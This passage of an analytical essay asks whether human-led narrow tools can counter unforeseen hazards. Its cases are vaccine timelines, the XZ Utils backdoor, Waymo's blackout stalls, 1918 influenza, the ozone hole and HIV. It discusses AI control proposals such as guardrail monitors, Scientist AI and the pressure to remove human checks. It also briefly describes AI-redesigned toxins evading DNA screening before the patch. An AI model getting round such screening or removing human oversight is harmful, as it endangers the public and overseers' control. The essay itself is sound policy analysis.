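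A real test began four months later, on 17 May 2026, when WHO declared an international emergency over an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo of Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola with no approved vaccine. Scientists already knew of the virus and had studied its relatives for years, so it was not an unforeseen hazard, and retooling should have been easier than for a completely new disease.

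CEPI reports that two vaccines made for the virus had reached the first stage of human trials by day 100. Volunteers received the first doses of Oxford's vaccine within 12 weeks and of Moderna's within 13. Vaccines of Oxford's type had taken twice as long to reach this stage in the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016. But the first test of whether either vaccine protects against the disease began only on 30 November, day 197, when Oxford's entered a larger trial in Congo. By then Congo had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026).

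Production did not cause the delay. Reuters' *UK begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* (2026) reported on 13 July that the Serum Institute of India had made about 620,000 doses of Oxford's vaccine in two weeks. Those doses existed at least 140 days before the trial that could show whether the vaccine works.

CEPI says the response was slowed by a shortage of earlier data on Bundibugyo from vaccine technologies that companies can adapt quickly, and by the lack of a rapid way to measure an immune response to the virus. Laboratories had useful samples from survivors but lost time arranging agreements to move them across borders, the kind of problem CEPI calls as much a matter of governance as of logistics. AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) reported that violence in the region, some of it against health workers, also made containment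 harder. A brilliant vaccine designer would have solved none of these problems. A general AI might have helped draft the agreements, but the governments and laboratories would still have had to sign them.

Two outbreaks in Uganda show how preparation can speed up a vaccine trial. In September 2022 the country confirmed an outbreak of Sudan virus, another cause of Ebola. A candidate vaccine already existed, but the outbreak ended before anyone could run a trial. When the virus returned in 2025, a trial of the same candidate began the week after the first patient died, according to Graphic Online's *Uganda begins Ebola vaccine trial after new outbreak*. Because the vaccine's design had not changed, the months saved came from preparation.

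Rwanda moved almost as fast against Marburg virus in 2024. The first doses arrived within nine days of the outbreak being declared, and more than 1,700 people received the vaccine, according to St Vincent Times' *Sabin Vaccine Institute Begins Marburg Vaccine Trial in U.S*. The trial had no placebo group, so it shows how quickly a vaccine can be deployed but not whether this one protects people. In both cases, somebody had chosen the virus years earlier and made a vaccine against it, which nobody can do for an unforeseen hazard.

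CEPI prepares for whole families of viruses by having researchers study a few members of each in advance, on the assumption that the next threat will probably be related to a virus they know. Many unforeseen viruses would then be minor variations on a problem researchers have already studied. This method depends on governments funding research before they know which virus it will be needed for. IPPS's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026) finds that research funding has fallen for most pathogens and types of product, and that most candidates have stalled in the first stage of human trials. Funding for adaptable technologies has held up better, but most of it comes from the US government.

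That dependence is a particular problem for mRNA vaccines, the easiest kind to retool. In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Other funders still support the technology. CEPI has committed up to $58.5 million to Moderna's Bundibugyo vaccine, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Launches Africa's First MMA Ebola Vaccine Trial Amid Outbreak* (2026). But funding one vaccine during an outbreak does not replace years of work on viruses that have not yet caused outbreaks. A government worried about unforeseen diseases could probably shorten its response more by restoring that work than by buying a better system for designing vaccines.

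### A patch for DNA screening

Software avoids most of these delays because it doesn't need clinical trials. For example, companies that make DNA to order use screening software to compare each order with genes for known dangerous proteins, so that they can refuse orders that match. The software recognises listed threats, much as antivirus programs do.

In 2023, while preparing for a workshop that October, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft worked with the biochemist David Baker to check whether the screening software would recognise AI-redesigned versions of a known toxin. The Tech (2025) reported that they sent sequences to four companies and virtually all the sequences passed the screening. In later, larger tests, thousands of altered sequences went undetected, according to Microsoft's page on *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design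 tools* (2025), the paper Wittmann and colleagues eventually published in *Science*.

GlobalSpec reports that the researchers then worked with the screening providers to update the threat databases and adjust the software, and that the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The improvement is very large, although the two results are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from an early test on one toxin and the second covers only the sequences that the researchers judged most dangerous. The patches took at most about two years, the time from the first test to publication in October 2025.

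Two years would be too slow against a fast epidemic. It was enough here because the defenders found the weakness themselves and kept the details quiet while they fixed it, and there is no sign that anyone had exploited it. The sequences were also computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have worked as toxins.

The patch helps the software recognise disguised versions of listed proteins, but the software still depends on the list. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting dangerous proteins that people might create in future remains a significant challenge. The case shows that people can retool a narrow recogniser when they know what it is missing, but here several scientists had to search deliberately to find the gap.

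### When retooling fails

Retooling cannot begin until somebody notices the threat, which can keep growing in the meantime. CEPI estimates that WHO heard about the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak three months after the first case, about COVID-19 after one month, and about Bundibugyo in less than two weeks. If cases double every ten days, they can increase roughly 500-fold in three undetected months. Slow diseases can stay hidden for much longer, as HIV did for decades. Even after the alarm in Congo, health workers kept finding Bundibugyo cases among people whom nobody had been monitoring. More testing and record-keeping would help find cases sooner, and so might an AI that spots odd patterns, provided somebody has collected the data.

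Retooling also requires an existing tool that nearly fits. Researchers had one for the coronavirus test, but those who built machine-learning models to read COVID-19 chest scans had almost no data to start from. When a hazard belongs to no familiar family, people have to invent the tool as well as adapt it, and three-day and nine-week responses are weak evidence of how long that would take. A general system that reasons well about unfamiliar problems would be most useful in such cases. Until it succeeded, people would depend on quarantine, stockpiles and other protections that work without an explanation of the hazard.

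Some hazards grow too fast for any system to be rebuilt in time. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, doubled its numbers about every 8.5 seconds at first and reached about 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Nobody could have noticed the worm, written a patch, tested it and installed it everywhere in that time, and even a very fast AI agent would have struggled with the testing and installation. Only defences already in place could have helped. Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Very fast hazards are a reason to automate the response, which can be as simple as a rule that cuts off any machine sending far more traffic than usual.

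If an adversary adapts, each repair is temporary. Suppose attackers need *a* days to find a way around a new patch, and defenders then need *r* days to notice and repair the hole. The defence works for a share *a*/(*a* + *r*) of the time. With 30 days for the attackers and 10 for the defenders, that is 75%. If AI makes both sides five times faster, the times fall to 6 and 2 days, but the share stays at 75%. If only the attackers get faster, it falls to 37.5%. The share therefore rises only if defenders speed up by a larger factor than attackers do. Even 75% is not enough if a single successful attack would be catastrophic.

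## Can people supply the general intelligence and keep the tools narrow?

The scientists who found the gap in DNA screening supplied the general intelligence themselves and used narrow tools for the rest. In this arrangement, which can be called human-led generality, people notice problems, explain them and decide what to do, while narrow systems do limited parts of the work. If this is enough to defend against unforeseen hazards, then human intelligence is neither too weak nor too slow, and step 4 of the argument is false.

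### What people can understand

Deutsch wants people to fix problems as well as avoid them, and he denies that they are too weak to do so. In Patel's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, he said that people could in principle reach any explanation an AGI could, because the brain is a universal computer, which can run any program another computer can if it has enough time and memory. A machine may think faster or remember more, but people can use the same technology to extend their own speed and memory.

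Martin Rees suspects that some ideas are beyond human brains, much as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replied that any special hardware those ideas required would be a kind of computer, so people could build an artificial version and add it to the brain.

Even if this is right, it concerns what people could eventually understand. Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults score in the lowest band of a literacy survey, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, but that some people would first have to learn a lot about the culture that produced it. Someone who needs years of study to understand a hazard can do little more in an emergency than someone who could never understand it.

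Deutsch also thinks no narrow AI could originate a truly new idea. When Patel asked about a program trained on financial history to make a trillion dollars, Deutsch answered that the value would come from the inventor's idea of how to search for trades. He gave the smartphone as an example of an idea that many people thought would fail, and said, "An AGI could have that idea, but no AI could." Patel then mentioned AlphaZero, a program that learned board games with almost no human guidance. Deutsch accepted that a machine might find good chess moves by itself, but not that it could create most of the value in an economy.

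That exception may be large. The search for a molecule that sticks to a virus has fixed rules and a clear test of success, as chess does, and the immune system finds such molecules without having any ideas. Deutsch's claim is more plausible for tasks that require an explanation, such as realising that a cluster of pneumonia cases is a new disease.

Deutsch's two claims together support human-led generality. People can reach the explanations they need, and narrow tools can't reach them alone, so people should do the explaining and use tools for speed and memory. But if narrow tools can't create explanations, they can't speed up that step, only the work around it, such as searching records or running simulations. Speeding up the explaining itself would require either a machine that can do it, which would be an AGI in Deutsch's sense, or making human brains think faster, which nobody yet knows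 how to do.

How much human delay matters depends on the hazard. An extra day of thought would hardly have delayed Moderna's vaccine, but the Slammer worm could have multiplied about 130-fold while someone spent a minute reading the alert.

### Proposals that leave people in charge

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to prevent AGI and superintelligence and build other kinds of AI instead. He describes AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he wants to prevent machines that have all three and are smarter than people. This category excludes a program that predicts protein shapes, because it is narrow, and a chatbot of roughly human ability that takes no action by itself. His rule is therefore looser than keeping every tool narrow, since a tool can cover many subjects if people do the acting.

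Aguirre would use hard global limits to keep the general capability of AI near the human level. *Keep the Future Human* leaves open going further later, with strong safety guarantees and after a global dialogue. This option would be slow to use in an emergency, because people facing a hazard beyond their understanding would have to agree to lift the limits, build a stronger system and check it while the harm grew. The proposal is much safer if Deutsch is right about the range of human thought.

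Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, is mainly about which tools to build first. One group of tools would help people understand what is happening, for example by forecasting new technologies or checking facts. Another would help them cooperate, by finding acceptable agreements or verifying treaties. The rest would target particular risks, for example by watching for pandemic viruses. Only this last group has to be designed for a danger someone has already identified. Better forecasting could help with hazards that nobody has listed, and better negotiation might have shortened the wait for agreements to move Bundibugyo samples across borders.

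Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that even a small gain in time can matter if it changes the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose a dangerous technology will appear in 24 months and the defence against it in 26. Speeding up the defence by three months would turn two months of exposure into a one-month lead. People can often do this without anyone else's agreement, whereas delaying the dangerous technology may need a consensus. Deutsch similarly told Patel that he would not want to stop risky research on viruses for good, but thought it might be reasonable to learn how to make laboratories more secure first.

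These tools carry risks too. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small clique seize power, or let groups extort others with credible threats. Some of the proposals also go beyond simple tools. They include automated research into AI safety, and perhaps AI systems with the power to enforce parts of a treaty, which would come close to being agents.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a more radical alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would be general but not an agent. It would have no goals to pursue in the world, and would try only to explain what it observes and answer questions. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would use those theories to calculate the probability of an answer:

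P(answer | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory, data)

For example, suppose the data on a strange illness give a 70% probability that it spreads through the air and a 30% probability that it spreads through water. If air filters have a 90% chance of slowing it in the first case and no chance in the second, the system should give a 63% chance that they will help. A system that used only the more likely theory would give 90%. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid this overconfidence by keeping rival theories in the calculation.

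Step 5 does not separate general AI from AI agents, but Scientist AI would be general without being an agent. A general adviser could make up for people being too weak, but not for them being too slow. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail, which would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if the chance was too high. A guardrail could work at machine speed, but it would be useful only if somebody had built agents for it to check.

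The design is still a research plan, and unforeseen hazards would be a hard test of it. If none of the system's theories includes the true cause of an illness, averaging over them can give a confident wrong answer.

### Why tools may not stay tools

Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tool AI, distinguished tools from agents by what they do after calculating which action would best achieve some aim. A tool shows the result to a person, whereas an agent takes the action. The two programs may be almost identical, so a tool that gives excellent advice is often easy to turn into an agent.

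In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that competition will push people to remove humans from the process. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law. If a human check takes up a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. Suppose a machine takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it, so the person accounts for 10% of the time. Once the machine needs only one minute, the person accounts for half, and further improvements to the machine can at most double the speed. So the faster the machine gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person.

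Gwern points to high-speed share trading, where the need for speed limits how many checks people can make. In 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern argues that with so few people involved, they struggle to understand a fault and intervene before the losses mount. This is good evidence of the pressure to automate, but a slower system would have been safer.

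Agents may also learn better than tools, because they can choose which data to collect instead of relying on what people give them. In a medical trial, for instance, researchers who check the results as they arrive can often stop early, while a fixed plan makes them wait for every patient. An agent investigating a new disease could similarly use the results of each experiment to choose the next. Gwern adds that an agent can always act as a tool by only giving advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

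Some agency may even appear without anyone choosing it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. If that is right, advocates of tool AI will have to keep checking that their systems still behave like tools.

These arguments explain why companies and armies will want agents, but they don't show that civilisation can't defend itself without them. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, although he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. A government that wanted human-led defences would have to resist that pressure in its own agencies as well as in private companies.

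A system can also gain the advantage in learning with little freedom to act in the outside world. Many of the choices Gwern describes happen inside a computer, such as which part of an image to examine or which examples to study next. A system can make those choices while people make every decision about the outside world. It can also propose an experiment for a scientist to approve. Approval takes some time, but usually little compared with the experiment itself.

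His proof that agents match tools depends on the agent having enough data to learn when not to act. Nobody can supply that data for a hazard that has not been described.

Speed is the more serious difficulty, but simple automatic rules can help, as they can against a fast computer worm. American stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when share prices fall by a certain percentage in a day. This gives people time to find out why, and it works because a pause does limited harm.

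### The half-second delay

Gwern's history of advanced chess, in which people and programs play as a team, suggests that people gradually become less useful. At first, strong human players chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes. People still contributed mainly by preparing the program's openings, including searching for new opening moves. But the rules of chess don't change, so it may be a poor guide to unforeseen hazards.

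A case from March 2024 shows what a curious person can add. XZ Utils is a free file-compression package included in most Linux systems. Somebody using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. Jia Tan then hid a backdoor in two releases. On some systems, it would have let the holder of a secret key take control of a computer through SSH, the standard program for remote login.

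Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident. While measuring the speed of some changes to the database, he noticed that failed SSH logins were using a surprising amount of processing power and taking about 0.8 seconds each instead of 0.3. He traced the extra time to the compression software and remembered that a memory checker had given an odd warning a few weeks earlier. He published his discovery on 29 March, 34 days after the first infected release and before the backdoor had reached most of the stable versions of Linux that companies use.

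This was an example of human-led generality. Both clues came from narrow tools. A memory checker gave the warning, and a profiler, which measures where a program spends its time, pointed to the compression software. But neither tool could show that the clues had one cause, or that the cause was malicious. An alarm for every half-second delay would have been useless, because computers slow down for many harmless reasons. The attacker, Jia Tan, had also prepared for automated checks by getting a public fuzzing service to switch off a feature that might have exposed the code.

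Freund said that the discovery took a lot of coincidences. He happened to be using a test version of Linux and measuring very small differences in speed, and he remembered the earlier warning. If the attacker had written faster code, there might have been no delay to notice. The case shows that people can catch backdoors, but we can't infer from it how often they do, because nobody can count the ones that are still hidden.

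A general AI might conceivably do the same work more reliably, since it could investigate thousands of odd delays that no engineer has time to pursue. But it wouldn't have to be an agent with control over the computers. Sending Freund a short explanation of the delay would have been enough, because the backdoor was easy to remove once people knew about it.

### When every machine needs help at once

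Freund could give one puzzle his full attention. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and employees of the driverless taxi company Waymo had to handle requests from many cars at once. The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may first send a remote employee a request to confirm that it can go.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble during the first hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

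The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in that area, not all of them at dark lights, and after over 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself. They also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). So the cars could usually handle a dark light. The difficulty was the number of requests reaching the same few people at once.

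The city's emergency staff had the same difficulty when they tried to reach Waymo. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports that they called its hotline 31 times and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The head of the emergency department said city responders had to move many stalled cars. In its filing, Waymo mentions only two that it knew of.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a failure develops. Suppose a company has 800 cars and 20 assistants, and each assistant can answer one request a minute. On an ordinary evening, each car sends a request after every 80 minutes of driving, so the assistants receive about 10 requests a minute and can answer 20. During a power cut, each car needs help after every 20 minutes of driving. At that rate, 800 moving cars would send 40 requests a minute, so cars stop faster than the assistants can restart them.

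The queue does not grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It settles when the cars still moving send 20 requests a minute, which takes 400 cars. The other 400 stand still, and each waits 20 minutes for an answer. In general, with N cars, c answers a minute and Z minutes of driving between requests, the wait in an overloaded system settles at

N/c − Z

If the fleet doubles but the staff does not, the assistants can still keep only 400 cars moving:

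| Situation | Cars | Assistants | Driving between requests | Wait for each answer | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 800 | 20 | 80 minutes | About 1 minute | About 10 |
| Power cut | 800 | 20 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 400 |
| Power cut, larger fleet | 1,600 | 20 | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 1,200 |
| Power cut, more staff | 800 | 40 | 20 minutes | About 1 minute | About 40 |
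| Power cut, one instruction to all cars | 800 | 20 | 200 minutes | About 1 minute | About 4 |

The example assumes that requests arrive evenly, so real waits would vary more. Its ratio of 40 cars to each assistant is close to the real one. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. Such a ratio works well when cars need help at different times, but a power cut leaves hundreds of them needing help at once. Extra staff would solve the problem but have little to do on ordinary days.

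The last row of the table resembles what Waymo did afterwards. The company now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and its staff can mark a whole region as blacked out, so one person can make the decision once for the whole fleet. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo's Chinmay Jain explained that cars in such a region no longer need to contact an assistant at each dark light.

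They could have made that decision on the day. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, who called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. The timing supports him. Some lights had been dark since noon, and by about 3 p.m. Waymo was already recalling some cars because its own buildings had lost power. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation rule during its early deployment and that the rule had worked in smaller power cuts. Its designers had foreseen dark traffic lights, but not what would happen when a much larger fleet met so many of them.

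A car with enough judgement to deal with anything unusual would not have needed to join the queue. This supports Gwern's argument, because judgement built into a machine is available in every copy, while human attention has to be divided among them. But all the cars in San Francisco faced the same surprise, so one human instruction could serve them all. Relying on people for general intelligence would work much less well if hundreds of machines each met a different surprise at the same time, because no single instruction would be right for all of them.

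People who are unsure what to tell a machine can sometimes stop it. In November 2026 several Waymo cars stalled during heavy rain in San Francisco, and the company halted its service for a day. It suspended the service again before the next storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Stopping is a sensible precaution for taxis, because passengers can stay at home or travel another way, but a hospital or a water supply has to keep running while people work out what has gone wrong.

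## What happened when past hazards came as a surprise?

During the 1918 influenza pandemic, hospitals had to treat patients while many scientists blamed the wrong microbe. Surprises like this one show what slows a response. If people were slow because they couldn't work out what was happening, a faster general intelligence might have saved many lives. It would have helped much less if they knew what to do but lacked the equipment, factories or political will.

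### Choosing the cases

Influenza in 1918, the ozone hole, HIV/AIDS and mirror bacteria are useful to compare because the harm or its cause surprised the people responsible for defence, good records exist of their response, and the outcomes differ. Scientists isolated the cause of the 1918 pandemic 15 years later, too late to help. The ozone layer is recovering, HIV still has no vaccine after more than 40 years, and nobody has yet made mirror bacteria. This section also covers COVID-19 and the XZ Utils backdoor.

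Such cases have serious limits as evidence, because hindsight makes answers look easier to find than they were. In 1918, much of the evidence suggested that a bacterium caused influenza. Even a clever adviser would have had only the evidence available at the time, and so might not have worked out that the cause was a virus.

Survivorship bias is a bigger problem. The historical record can't include a hazard that killed everyone, and hazards of that size matter most to the argument. The record also leaves out hazards that are still doing harm unnoticed, which makes people look better at noticing hazards than they are.

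And six cases are very few. Suppose that a share q of serious surprises are ones that only a much faster general intelligence could stop. The chance that six cases picked at random include none of them is

(1 − q)⁶

If q is 39%, this chance is still about 5%. So even if none of the six cases were of that kind, more than a third of all serious surprises could be. The six cases are also not a random sample, because well-documented responses are more likely to have gone well.

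### Influenza, 1918

According to *Behavioural responses to influenza pandemics*, health authorities soon recognised that the 1918 influenza pandemic resembled the one of 1889–90, and they expected three waves, with the second being the worst. The second wave was the worst, as they expected. *The influenza of 1918* describes how this wave appeared in late August and peaked among American civilians in October and November. The wave killed enough people to lower American life expectancy by 12 years.

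Doctors in 1918 did not know what caused influenza. In 1892 the German bacteriologist Richard Pfeiffer had announced that it came from a bacterium he had found in patients. Researchers in 1918 found the same bacterium in many of the sick, though not all, and several laboratories made vaccines against it. A few scientists suspected something smaller, because fluid from patients sometimes seemed to cause the disease even after passing through a filter that stopped bacteria, but their experiments gave conflicting results. Nobody isolated the virus from a human patient until 1933, when British researchers did so by infecting ferrets. The United States first approved an influenza vaccine in 1945.

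Cities closed schools and banned gatherings in the meantime. Markel, Lipman and colleagues (2007), in *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic*, compared 43 cities over 24 weeks. They measured how many days passed between the date when a city's death rate from influenza and pneumonia reached twice its normal level and the date of its first major measure. These figures for five of the cities show how untidy the pattern was:

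| City | Days before the first measure | Total days of measures, counting each kind separately | Excess deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| St Louis | 1 | 143 | 358 |
| Pittsburgh | 7 | 53 | 807 |
| Philadelphia | 8 | 51 | 748 |
| Grand Rapids | 17 | 62 | 211 |
| St Paul | 35 | 28 | 413 |

Across all 43 cities, those that acted sooner tended to have fewer deaths. The rank correlation was 0.37, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one, so the order in which cities acted accounts for about 14% of the variation in their ranking by deaths. Early action was more strongly linked to a later peak, with a correlation of −0.74.

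Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch's *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (2007) studied 17 cities. Peak death rates were about 50% lower in cities that took several measures early, according to the abstract, as quoted in Healthcare Economist's *public health interventions during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (2007). Total deaths were only about 20% lower, and the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker.

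Those two figures differ because people who had avoided infection were still vulnerable when the measures ended. CIDRAP News' *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007) reports that few cities kept their measures going for more than six weeks. In a related study of 16 cities, Martin Bootsma and Neil Ferguson estimated that the measures reduced total deaths by 10% to 30% in the most successful ones. "Largely they were just delaying the inevitable," Ferguson told Scientific American. Delay is very valuable if a vaccine arrives in the meantime, but a vaccine was still 27 years away in 1918.

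Critics have questioned even these modest benefits. The historian John Barry disputes Markel's dates for New York and Chicago, which had relatively few deaths and which the study counts among the earliest cities to act. In *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago* (2007), he argues that New York never imposed the quarantine its health commissioner announced to the newspapers. The health department's reports included details as minor as the number of laboratory flasks washed, but did not mention a quarantine. Chicago closed its theatres 21 days after the date in the study. Markel's group defended its account with newspaper reports from the time, but Barry traced those back to the commissioner.

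Barry wondered whether these two errors could make the findings statistically insignificant. Recalculating from the study's own table without the two cities lowers the correlation between late action and total deaths only from 0.37 to about 0.33. Counting New York as the last city to act and using Barry's date for Chicago lowers it to about 0.25, slightly too weak to be statistically significant. So the result for total deaths depends heavily on who is right about the two cities.

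A correlation also cannot show that the measures saved lives, because cities chose them in response to the epidemic. The economist Robert Barro tried to avoid this problem in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic* (2020). The second wave reached the Boston area early, so cities farther away usually had more warning and kept measures in place for longer. Barro used distance from Boston to predict how long each city's measures lasted and compared those predictions with the death tolls. His estimate implies that about 47 more days of measures would have reduced total deaths by about 8%, but an effect of that size could easily be due to chance. The effect on peak deaths was much clearer. The method assumes that distance from Boston made no other difference to deaths, which is hard to check.

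Isolated places, which unlike large wartime cities could keep the virus out altogether, provide stronger evidence. *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* (Khakurel, Sattenspiel and Mamelund, 2025) found that 8 of the 14 Alaskan localities studied avoided the autumn outbreak this way.

The main bottleneck was a lack of understanding and of the tools needed to gain it. Someone who thinks general AI would have made a great difference can point out that filters and ferrets both existed in 1918. Researchers lacked the idea of combining them in the right experiment, and a better thinker might have had it years before 1933.

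But this would have come too late for the people who died that autumn. Boston recorded its first case on 4 September and its highest death rate on 3 October. Even the COVID-19 vaccine, which drew on another century of science, took nearly a year. In 1918 a faster intelligence could have helped most by persuading cities to act earlier and for longer, which several health officials were already recommending. A faster intelligence might also have greatly reduced deaths in later influenza seasons.

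### The ozone hole

Scientists had partly foreseen the danger to the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the layer and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. But the location and speed of the damage surprised scientists. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recall that scientists expected the first effects about 40 kilometres up, where there is little ozone, and expected total ozone to fall by only about 1% per decade.

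In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s, but only in the southern spring.

Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, dismissed as a myth the popular story that NASA would have discovered the Antarctic ozone hole first if its software had not discarded the low satellite readings as errors. If true, the story would be a clear example of a narrow tool missing something its designers did not expect. McPeters was replying to the statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim, who had written to him while trying to trace the story. Pukelsheim published the result in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990).

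McPeters explained that the software flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units as a possible error but never threw it away. (If all the ozone overhead came down to sea level, 100 Dobson units would form a layer one millimetre thick.) The limit was reasonable, since nobody had reported a reliable value that low before 1983. In mid-1984, while processing data from October 1983, the team noticed a sudden increase in flags. To check the satellite, they looked at data from a ground station at the South Pole, which reported a normal 300 units. That reading was wrong because the station's operators had used the wrong wavelengths of light.

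The later account by Bhartia and McPeters partly supports the story. The software estimated ozone by comparing each measurement with 21 standard profiles, whose totals ran from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably process values far outside that range, so it rejected many of the Antarctic readings until the scientists extended the profiles to lower totals. The software could not interpret the ozone hole, as step 2 of the argument would lead us to expect, but it flagged the problem and people then worked out what the readings meant.

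Very little of the delay that followed was thinking time. NASA's satellite took the crucial readings in October 1983, and the team showed its first map at a conference in August 1985, 22 months later:

| Period | What the team was waiting for |
|---|---|
| October 1983 to June 1984 | Slow computers to process the data |
| June to October 1984 | Correct measurements from the South Pole |
| October to December 1984 | Preparation of a summary for the conference |
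| December 1984 to August 1985 | The conference itself |

Bhartia and McPeters say the NASA team found the anomaly within hours of processing the data and analysed it within days. A much faster thinker would have saved some of those days and perhaps part of the autumn, but better communication could have saved months. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm low ozone over Halley Bay, but the letter went to a centre that did not run the satellite instruments. The next summer, the NASA team needed a second set of measurements. Shanklin's group had one, but neither group knew about the other's results.

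Explaining the hole took longer because the existing models included reactions between gases but left out reactions on the surfaces of clouds. In winter, the air high above Antarctica becomes so cold that thin clouds form even though the air is very dry. Most chlorine from CFCs is held in compounds that don't destroy ozone, but these compounds react on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms. Each atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules because the reactions release it again each time. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986, and instruments flown through the hole in August and September 1987 detected the chlorine compounds that the theory required.

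Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the flights that produced this evidence were still under way. Bhartia and McPeters note that plans to phase out the gases had begun before the hole was discovered, and that the discovery arguably had no direct influence on the signing. But they have no doubt that it helped persuade the public and policymakers to accept the treaty's restrictions. The first version required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments ended nearly all CFC production in rich countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010.

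CFCs can last for a century in the air, so recovery is slow. A United Nations-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level around 2066. American government scientists ranked the 2025 ozone hole as the fifth smallest since 1992.

The longest delay was political. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the treaty, mostly in dispute over whether a plausible danger justified the cost of replacing a useful product. The best case for a more powerful intelligence is that it might have predicted the cloud reactions in the 1970s. A forecast of a continent-sized hole would have been much harder to ignore than one of 1% ozone loss per decade, and could have brought the treaty forward by years. The intelligence could have made that forecast as a scientific adviser, without any power to act.

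### HIV and AIDS

HIV crossed from chimpanzees to people in central Africa early in the twentieth century and spread for decades before doctors noticed a new disease. In the spring of 1981 Sandra Ford, who handled requests for rare drugs at the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), saw that doctors kept ordering a treatment for an unusual pneumonia and could not explain why their patients' immune systems were so weak. On 5 June the CDC reported five cases of the pneumonia among young gay men in Los Angeles.

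Researchers worked out how AIDS spread before they knew what caused it. By March 1983 the pattern of cases pointed to a germ that passed through sex and blood, and from mothers to babies. Two months later Françoise Barré-Sinoussi, Luc Montagnier and colleagues in Paris reported finding a virus. American researchers produced strong evidence in 1984 that it caused AIDS, and US regulators licensed a blood test in March 1985.

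Experts had a good explanation of AIDS early enough to allow some protection, but those who had to act did not accept it in time. In January 1983 CDC staff urged blood banks to question donors and test them for past hepatitis B, which most AIDS patients had also had. The blood banks mostly refused to do the test, partly because of the expense and partly because they doubted that blood spread AIDS. About half of Americans with haemophilia caught HIV from the blood products used to treat their condition.

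Treatment was harder. Chemists had made the first drug, AZT, in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment. Laboratory tests in 1985 showed that it stopped HIV from multiplying, and regulators approved it in 1987. But patients soon got worse again because the virus became resistant.

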